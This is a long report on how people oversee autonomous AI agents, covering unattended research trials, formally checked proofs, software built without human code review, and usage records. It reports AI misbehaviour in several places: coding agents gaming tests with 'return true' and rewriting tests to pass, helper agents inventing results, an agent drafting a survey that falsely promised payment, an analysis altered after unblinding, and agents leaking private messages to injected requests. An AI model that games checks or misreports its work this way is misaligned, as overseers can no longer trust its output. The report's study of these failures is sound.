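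The December trial is even less informative about how agents judge authority, because its agents dealt with customers, not twenty researchers trying to exploit them. Attacks hidden in web pages and files now rarely succeed against the latest Claude models in coding tests. Polite emails from plausible colleagues are a different problem, since an office agent is supposed to act on many of them. The agents that gave away private messages in February ran on models that companies have since replaced, and nobody has published a comparable trial of their successors.

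## Trials in which agents did research unattended

When an agent runs a shop, the bank balance shows whether it is losing money, whatever the agent reports. Some research can be checked just as independently. A program can verify a mathematical proof step by step, and a score can show whether one model learns faster than another. But no program can reliably determine whether an experiment was worth running or whether its results support the conclusion. Agents have now done all these kinds of research with little supervision, and how much a person still has to read varies greatly from one kind to another.

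### Two papers graded by the people who knew the answer

Most tests of AI research ability either use tasks that a program can score or send AI-written papers to blind peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that both have serious gaps. A program can't score the choice of a hypothesis, and peer review is erratic. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

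Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, rented GPUs for experiments and full web access.

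| | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can researchers separate and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights? | Can an alarm detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data? |
| What the agent did | Dropped its planned positive finding after an early test and ended without a clear method of control | Tried several alarms, then argued that none using the model's internals could beat simpler methods |
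| Main objection | Hand-picked traits and choices that seemed to follow the results | A sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts |
| Model credit left unused | Almost two-thirds | 59% |
| Grade, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents managed the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve. Apart from practical setup, people stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

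The agents went wrong in deciding what to test and when to give up. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The tabular data agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. It relied mostly on data that it had altered artificially. Its fallback method beat two published ones on that data, but the method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes in data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

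An automated reviewer read the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

A lab with many such projects could let an automated reviewer screen the papers and have experts read only those that pass. The trial can't show whether this would work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Anthropic's study of planted commands had the same limitation.

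Dishonesty was a relatively minor problem. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught all five. Most of the results the graders saw were real but didn't answer the question, and rerunning the code wouldn't have exposed that.

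Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of review takes experts days. Each agent used somewhat more than $1,000 of model credit, about what an expert paid $100 an hour would earn in a day and a half. A team that hands its research questions to agents could therefore easily spend more on judging the papers than on producing them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. One of the trial's organizers was a co-author of the tabular data paper, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have led them to write up weak negative results. The findings about the page limit and the drop to 0.60, however, don't depend on anyone's preferences.

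Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and most of the same faults appeared. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for the writing. Newer models may do better.

### An experiment with nothing to compare

Some faults in open-ended research are much easier to see. In the AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes what happened when the organizers asked six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects.

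The agents decided to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. Opus 4.1 proposed 126 participants and 90 experimental conditions, the versions of the experience that the researcher compares. The agents had no budget or laboratory, so they had to scale the plan down, and in doing so they lost the conditions altogether. Over two weeks they recruited 39 people to a survey that didn't vary anything, so there was no effect to measure. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline with a machine-written summary, indicates that the agents noticed this only after collecting the responses.

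Anyone who has taken a course in experimental methods could have found this fault by reading the survey for a few minutes before it went out. After that, analysis could not repair it. A brief human check just before data collection would probably have helped more here than a long review of the final report.

The organizers did step in over a different problem, which was that the agents' early forms promised participants money and confidentiality that the agents couldn't provide. They asked the agents to reconsider the design. GPT-5 also drafted a survey that falsely mentioned payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone. When they stepped in, the organizers also reminded the agents that they could recruit by email and Twitter, which turned out to work best. The agents therefore recruited their 39 participants partly with human help.

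### Physics analyses with one human gate

Agents' results are easier to check in particle physics, because many measurements already have published values. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) reports six analyses of archived collider data carried out by Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8. Each began with a prompt of a few lines and took roughly ten hours.

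Particle physicists normally hide the decisive data from themselves until they have fixed their method, so that they can't adjust the method towards the answer they expect. Moreno and colleagues put their one required human check at the moment of unblinding, when the analyst first looks at that data:

1. The agent plans the analysis and develops it without looking at the hidden data. AI reviewers must approve each stage. One of them sees only the assignment and the draft, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would.
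2. The agent runs the analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data and stops.
3. A physicist receives a summary, a checklist and the draft, and then approves the work, asks for changes or halts it.
4. If the physicist approves, the agent analyzes all the data and writes the final report.

Afterwards, people examined only two of the six analyses closely. One measured how strongly the Higgs boson shows up in a particular kind of decay. Its result was consistent with the value published by CMS, the CERN experiment that had recorded the data, and a rebuild of the statistical model in separate software gave a matching result. The other was apparently the first measurement of how sprays of particles split in electron–positron collisions. No published value exists to compare it with, so Moreno and colleagues offer it as a candidate for others to verify. They hadn't vetted the remaining four analyses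 to the standard of their own publications.

Eight of the nine numbers with published counterparts fell within two standard errors of the published values. That is encouraging, though large uncertainties make agreement easier. The agent's Higgs result was 1.20 ± 1.13, where 1 is the theoretical prediction and 0 would mean no signal, so the data could hardly distinguish the two. For the other measurements, the agents could search the older experiments' published papers. Knowing the accepted answer may have influenced their choices, as it can with human physicists.

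The Higgs analysis also shows that a single approval step can miss later changes. The first result after unblinding was 0.34. The agent then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the main background process with a measurement it had already made but not used, and the result moved to 1.20. The agent made this change after seeing the first result, which blinding is supposed to prevent, although the new version may well be better. The first result was already compatible with theory, given its uncertainty. A physicist who approved the unblinding and later read only the final number wouldn't know about the change.

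The AI reviewers did catch some serious mistakes. For example, they found that a draft of the particle-splitting analysis used an oversimplified treatment of errors to claim that it ruled out standard simulations, and they forced a revision. Moreno and colleagues say the agents' most characteristic weakness was to diagnose a problem correctly and then leave it unfixed. The agents in the shadow evaluations did much the same when they answered criticism with caveats. A person with little time might therefore do well to start with the limitations section of an agent's report and ask which of the listed problems should have stopped the work.

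These trials don't give an error rate. Moreno and colleagues ran the Higgs analysis only once with each of three models. The results differed, and one was slightly below zero. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (November 2026) concludes that earlier studies don't yet establish how reliably an agent can reconstruct and extend a complete collider analysis.

### Karpathy's overnight loop

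A researcher can avoid most of this reading by choosing a task in which one number decides what counts as progress. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program called autoresearch that does this for the training of a language model. The agent repeats the same cycle:

1. It makes one change to a single file of training code.
2. It trains a small model for five minutes.
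3. It reads a score that measures how well the new model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It logs the result and starts again.

Karpathy's setup lets an agent run about 100 experiments in a night. His instructions tell the agent not to stop and ask whether to continue, because the user might be asleep. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster.

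Unreviewed work is fairly safe here because a bad change wastes only five minutes before the agent undoes it. *L* in the cost formula is therefore tiny for each experiment, and nobody has to read the 680 that failed. The agent also can't edit the file that prepares the data and calculates the score, which prevents the most obvious way of cheating.

Training results vary a little from run to run, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement when judged by a single score. If this happened with only 3% of useless changes (an invented figure), 700 experiments would produce about 20 false improvements, as many as the agent found in all. Karpathy's test on a larger model is a good safeguard because it is a separate measurement, and it shows that the changes helped as a group, though some of them may have done nothing.

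An agent can also improve the score by breaking something the score doesn't measure. Suppose an agent has to make an online shop's checkout faster, and it finds that skipping the sales tax calculation saves time. The score improves, the loop keeps the change, and later changes build on it. Software Mansion, a software company, therefore advises people who use such loops to add a robust set of tests so that the agent can discard changes that break something, but tests catch only the faults somebody thought to check for.

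Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. This may be true, but somebody has to choose the metric, and neither of the questions in the shadow evaluations came with one. A lab could use the automated reviewer's grade as the metric. The agent would then keep whatever raised the grade, but nobody has shown that the reviewer can tell a good paper from a bad one, so the grade might rise without the research improving.

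### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has a far stricter automatic check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small core program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" and carry on, but the gap remains visible. If a proof has no such gaps and uses only the standard axioms, the theorem, exactly as written, follows from those axioms.

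*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in some 14 million lines of Lean. No human referee could read that much carefully, but Lean's kernel can check the whole proof without the fatigue that affects people answering permission prompts.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much human reading a proof checker can replace. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in the proof checker Lean and verify it.

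While working on the problem, the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages. At five seconds each, reading them would take a person 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the checker, so people can know that the proof is right without reading the messages or taking the company's word for it.

OpenAI's staff guided where the agents searched. They chose the versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. But the checker meant they didn't have to approve each step of the argument.

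### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean's kernel checks the theorem as typed, which may not be the theorem the person intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, but mistakenly writes "at most two" in the formal version. An agent could then pair every prime with itself and finish the proof in a few lines, because there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

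Experts do find such problems. In January 2026, a user of the discussion forum Lean Zulip (2026) examined the formal statement behind an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes and judged it wrong. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow's discussion of OpenAI's proof, commented that a badly coded problem statement is a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean itself.

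People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is much less work than reading the proof, but it includes checking the definitions that every term in the theorem depends on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote all the Lean code for a major result in quantum computing theory. The human team and an author of the original proof audited the main theorem and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's basic building blocks. They checked for conclusions that were weaker than the original and for assumptions that the original did not make.

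OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can be compared with a fixed statement of the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, published four precise versions in 2000, and the proof establishes the two that say a flow can break down. OpenAI's later proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the strong nuclear force, was harder for experts to examine. It shows that the theory's quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and checking this requires a formal test of what counts as Yang–Mills theory.

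A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. In a November 3 statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions matched the standard ones and that the formal proof agreed with the informal account. They had finished by November 25, and reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had proposed as a test was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

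The result was correct, but the checker alone did not give sufficient grounds for accepting it, because a weaker construction might also have passed the original test. In the cost formula, a proof checker brings *c* close to 1 for errors of logic but leaves it at zero for a wrong statement, so the time experts save on the proof is best spent checking the definitions.

### Whom to credit

A proof checker also can't identify where a proof's ideas came from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The Yang–Mills committee likewise found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction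 rests on.

Priority is harder to settle because formal proofs now appear so quickly. Fortnow writes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained on closely related problems. The two had used AI models, including OpenAI's. They moved the release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers was "AI slop".

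Quanta reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before it was released, and says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used. A later audit of those prompts and the agents' messages could show what people told the agents and which papers the agents drew on, but not what a model had learned in training. OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

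## Software shipped without human code review

A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a proof that none of them has read. Most software can't be checked this way, because nobody writes down exactly what it should do in every situation. Programmers have relied on tests and on a colleague who reviews each change before it goes live, but some teams have now stopped doing this review. Dan Shapiro, who sorts AI-assisted programming into five levels, calls the highest one the Dark Factory, after plants where robots work with the lights off.

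Companies are tempted to skip human code review because agents write code faster than people can read it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, so part of the gain did not lead to more finished software. Dropping human review would remove this bottleneck, but a larger share of changes also needed revision, which suggests that reviewers were still finding things to fix.

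### How StrongDM's factory worked

StrongDM sold software that controls who can reach which of a company's computer systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues formed a team that would write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) described the method publicly the following February. The team's two rules were that people must not write the code and must not review it.

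McCarthy's account and StrongDM's *The Principles* describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. People say what they want. This can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
2. They prepare scenarios, which are step-by-step stories of a customer using the software, and usually keep them outside the code base, where the coding agents can't see them.
3. Coding agents write the program.
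4. Simulated customers, also agents, work through the scenarios. The program runs against copies of the outside services it depends on.
5. A model judges whether each run would have satisfied the customer. The share of satisfactory runs is the satisfaction score.
6. Results go back to the coding agents, and the cycle repeats until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

The copied services included Slack, Jira, Google Docs and Okta, which handles company logins. Thousands of test runs an hour against the real services would have hit usage limits and cost money, and some of the failures the team wanted to simulate would have been dangerous. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that coding agents built the copies largely from the services' public documentation. The team aimed for each copy to work with the popular software libraries that programmers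 use to connect to the real service. Without this outside standard, agents could misread the documentation in the same way when building the program and the copy, and every scenario would still pass.

Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations from a team that was three months old. He was surprised that they had chosen security software, which he considered the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed code.

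StrongDM's software factory saved its engineers' time, but writing and checking code this way was expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room to improve. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting if it really costs that much. At $50 an hour, $1,000 would pay for 20 hours of human review a day, although StrongDM's money also paid for writing the code.

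### Why the scenarios are hidden

The team began with ordinary tests, but its agents found ways around them. McCarthy gives the single line "return true" as an example of the shortcuts his agents took. In a program that decides whether a user may open a folder, that line would let everybody in and still pass a test that an authorized user can open the folder. More tests help only up to a point, because an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match whatever the code does.

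A hidden scenario might test whether an accountant who has left the company can still open the payroll folder. The coding agent can't tailor its code to a check it hasn't seen, so the reliable way to pass is to handle departures properly. Researchers who train models hold back some of their data for the same reason. Willison compares using hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective.

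This protection can weaken. If the cycle continues until the hidden scenarios pass, the coding agents get some information about the scenarios from each failure. After enough rounds, the program may work better on those scenarios than it does for real customers. A team could check for this by writing new scenarios after the agents finish and comparing the program's scores on the old and new ones. McCarthy doesn't report such a comparison.

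A graded satisfaction score suits software that contains an AI model, because such software can behave differently each time it runs. But the score can be high even when the software fails one scenario every time. Suppose 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and 980 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, for a score of 98%. If all 20 failures come from the scenario about the departed accountant, the program never locks out former employees.

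The judge may also be wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a model may share the blind spots of the model it grades, whereas a human tester brings different assumptions. Anthropic's shop had a similar weakness when one agent supervised another that ran on the same model. Hiding the scenarios prevents cheating but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models share.

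### What the scenarios miss

Security is the most serious gap, because the scenarios describe what customers do and attackers look for weaknesses that no scenario covers. For example, a program might let in anyone who adds a certain word to a web address, and thousands of simulated customers could use it for months without typing that word. StrongDM's principles list adversarial use among the materials that a team can feed into the cycle, so the company had considered attackers, but the cycle can test only the attacks that a person or model has proposed.

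Upkeep is harder to test because the problems appear later. If an agent copies the rule for departing employees into six places, the program works correctly as long as all six agree. When the company changes the rule, an agent may update five copies and miss the sixth. A human reader would probably have objected to the copying at the start. The factory relies on agents to do the maintenance too, and the scenarios must still pass after every change. That may be enough for faults the scenarios cover, but untidy code could still make cycles longer and more expensive.

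People also leave out requirements they take for granted. An agent told to delete an employee's account might also delete shared files that colleagues still use. If no scenario checks for those files afterwards, the score won't change. A person reviewing the code might have asked whether the files should be deleted.

Running more tests doesn't close these gaps. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate for runs like those is probably below about 0.3%. A system with 10,000 logins a day could still have up to 30 failures daily, and the estimate doesn't apply to situations outside the scenarios.

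### What became of the factory

McCarthy gives no figures for bugs, outages or security flaws, and doesn't say how many customers depended on the factory's code. The account shows that three people could build working software this way, but not whether that software was safer or more reliable than reviewed code. Outsiders can examine some of the output, because the team released a system for storing agents' records, with about 32,000 lines of code. It also released its coding agent, Attractor, as three specification files with no code, for users to give to their own agents.

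Delinea, which also sells access security, completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5, 2026, a month after the description appeared (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy now runs a company named Diffusion, which, according to his speaker profile on Sched, builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

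Delinea has since put more emphasis on checks. *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Delinea is using Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its own code for storing and managing passwords and other credentials. StrongDM's rules would have allowed this, since they barred only human reviewers. Delinea also works with Yubico, a maker of physical security keys, on a product for software factories that requires a verified person to authorize high-consequence actions. The key proves that somebody approved the release, but that person may not have read any of the code.

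### Code that passes tests but not review

No defect figures are available from StrongDM, so the next best evidence comes from asking experienced people to judge code that has already passed its tests. In March, METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. An agent writes a patch, a small change meant to fix the problem, and tests the agent hasn't seen determine whether the patch works.

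METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The five models that wrote the patches dated from between mid-2024 (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the second half of 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

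The maintainers also judged 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR counted 68% as a full score. On this scale, a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

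That half isn't a defect rate, because it includes patches that were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which matters less if only agents will read the code. Other patches broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, and those faults affect users whoever reads the code. This second group is more worrying for a software factory, because even hidden tests didn't catch those faults.

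METR's agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the conditions were also lenient, since the maintainers didn't count missing tests against the agents and the tasks were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. A factory that repeats its cycle many times might produce better patches than METR's agents did, but it also has to produce whole programs.

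Newer models would probably do better, but SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good way to measure this. OpenAI advised against using it in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data may have included the problems or their solutions. AI Beat (2026) describes a replacement for part of METR's test, FrontierCode, which the company Cognition released in June. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing its tasks and grading rules. The rules test whether a maintainer would merge the code, including whether it breaks anything that used to work.

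### Who reviews the AI companies' own code

The Chinese report *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (Huxiu, June 2026) says AI generated 75% of Google's new code and Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code. These figures don't measure how much code shipped without human review, because either company could have had a person read every line.

One team at OpenAI went about as far as StrongDM. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product the team built over five months with no manually written code. OpenAI's staff used it daily, and some outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and says the product sometimes breaks and gets fixed.

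ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lopopolo, adds that people on the team don't review code either. Output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5. At that rate, an engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading pull requests would have 34 minutes for each, so a team working at that speed couldn't easily bring back human review. Pull request counts are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can split one job into many small changes or spend several fixing its own mistakes.

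Most arrangements fall between a dark factory and a human reading every change. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls this middle ground a "twilight factory" in *Agency and Agents* (August 2026), an essay on how much initiative to leave to AI. Anthropic's well-documented process for Claude Code falls in between, because automated checks cover every change and people examine only some of them.

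The Claude Code team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing incidents or reverts (removals of merged changes), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Claude now writes about 90% of the product's code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists the main checks.

| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reads the change |
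| AI review | Several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and only findings that survive the vote appear |
| Security review | A separate check blocks the merge until somebody or some agent resolves its findings |
| Required tests | Any failure blocks the merge |
| Risk rating | An automated classifier decides how many people must approve |

*When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026) reports that a change to documentation may need no human approval, while a high-risk change needs approval from two people. The Claude Code team hopes to need at most one person per pull request, according to *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (Human Coders News, 2026). Matching review to risk saves human attention for the changes where an error would do the most harm. But if the classifier rates a dangerous change as harmless,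 that change ships without human review.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These are the best published figures on lightly reviewed code from any of these companies, and they are encouraging, but the number of bad changes may still have risen. For example, if 1,000 changes with 50 reverts became 2,000 changes with a 40% lower revert rate, there would be 60 reverts. Customers would get more useful work for each mistake but encounter slightly more mistakes in total.

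The fall in reverts may have causes other than the review process. As claudenews points out, the team may have given agents safer work, or switching new features on gradually may have contained some failures before they counted as incidents. The models may also have improved over the summer. Reverts happen only when somebody notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success.

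paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In his own work he had a second model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is one developer's record, and he may have asked for a second opinion mainly on changes that worried him, so 57% is a poor estimate for other teams. It does suggest that adding a reviewer from another company is worth trying. It costs far less than adding a person and may fail in different places.

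The people still involved may know less about the product than reviewers used to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review between agents overnight. Someone who approves it in the morning has to judge the result without fully knowing the code.

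Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI review as a first filter. Huxiu reports that its system did 131,246 reviews in a month at an average cost of $1.19 each. At $50 an hour, that would pay for about 86 seconds of a person's time, too little to read much code. Cloudflare's engineers can override the system, and they still decide questions about architecture and effects on other systems. Used this way, AI can take over the inexpensive, repetitive part of review, but not the whole job.

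### Who answers for code that nobody has read

If software like StrongDM's let an intruder in because of a subtle error that no person ever saw, responsibility could lie with the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. The Stanford article raises this question and argues that product liability, professional licensing and contracts all developed without such software in mind.

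Customers would also have trouble judging an honest vendor. The vendor could say that agents wrote the product, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and the satisfaction score was above the vendor's threshold. But no industry standard sets a sufficient score, and no established audit covers the copies. The contract would probably disclaim liability with the same wording that software contracts used in 1996.

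The unchanged contract weakens part of the argument, because it means customers had little protection even when people reviewed every line. A company can also be held accountable for what it sells without proof of who wrote it. The article's concern about explaining failures is more convincing. If people stop reading code for years, they may be unable to work out why a system failed or how to repair it. Agents may well find the fault, but the company would then depend on a model to explain a mistake that the same model might have made.

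Supporters of software factories reply that testing outcomes works better than reading code. StrongDM says "validation replaces code review", meaning that people define what the software should do and scenarios are used to test whether it does. There is a good case for this. If access fails only when two managers change the same permission at the same moment, each line may look right to a reader, but thousands of test runs an hour have a fair chance of triggering the fault. Dropping code review also loses little where a hurried reviewer would have caught very little.

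The secret word in the web address is the opposite case, since ordinary use will never trigger it but a careful reader of the code might see it at once. The reply is therefore strongest for software whose failures show up in normal use and are easy to reverse, and weakest for security software like StrongDM's. A security company could reasonably let agents build most of its product and still have an expert read the few hundred lines that control access.

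Better testing also doesn't settle who is responsible for the code, and some organizations assign that responsibility to a person. Linux, the open-source operating system, allows AI-assisted code but requires a human to review it, sign for it and disclose the AI's part, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's Claude Code team uses the rule "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges code is responsible for it. Osmani (2026), in *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, likewise says a software factory should have an owner. The Linux rule is stricter because the responsible person must read the code, and no one could honestly follow it at 70 pull requests a week.

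The Stanford article suggests another option, a vendor warranty tied to satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of copied services. Nobody had offered one by February, partly because insurers had no way to price it. A warranty would at least give vendors a reason to write demanding scenarios, because easy ones would let faulty software score well and lead to expensive claims. To settle those claims, vendors would have to keep the specification, scenarios and test runs for each release. An investigator could then tell whether people had left out a requirement or the agents had failed to meet one.

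## How people oversee agents in daily use

The software teams that stopped reading their agents' code did so as a policy, but most people who use agents have none. They answer permission prompts or switch them off, read a result closely or skim it, and stop the agent when something looks wrong. Companies that sell agents can measure some of these habits from usage records, and researchers have learned about others through interviews.

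### A million tool calls rated by a model

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* came out in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. It uses two sets of records. The first is from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see when the user interrupted. The second covers thousands of customers who build their own agents on Claude through the public API, but Anthropic sees only single tool calls there and can't reliably join them into sessions.

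The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing bad would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it was working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

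| Group of similar tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the ratings are better for comparing groups than for judging any single group. For example, a risk score of 2.2 looks low for an agent that trades by itself, but it may be fair if most of the trades were simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades went through.

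Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The researchers checked some of these judgments by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, it could mistake a message that the agent was only moderating for an instruction. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

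That bound applies only to human involvement that is visible in the call. A customer's staff may read every report an agent drafts before anyone uses it, and Anthropic would not see this. A person can also count as "involved" for typing the request without checking the result. The share of calls that no person ever checked could therefore be well above or below 27%.

The 0.8% rate of irreversible calls is reassuring for a single call but less so for a long job. If those calls were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would contain at least one about 55% of the time. They surely aren't, since an agent that edits files may never make one, while an agent that answers customers makes them constantly. The sample also counts calls, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where many actions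 are easy to undo.

The most useful number for oversight would be the share of calls that are both irreversible and unwatched, but the two averages don't determine it. Anywhere from none to all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample could have been unwatched.

### From approving to interrupting

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran the agent with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still paying attention. They interrupted in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

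Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

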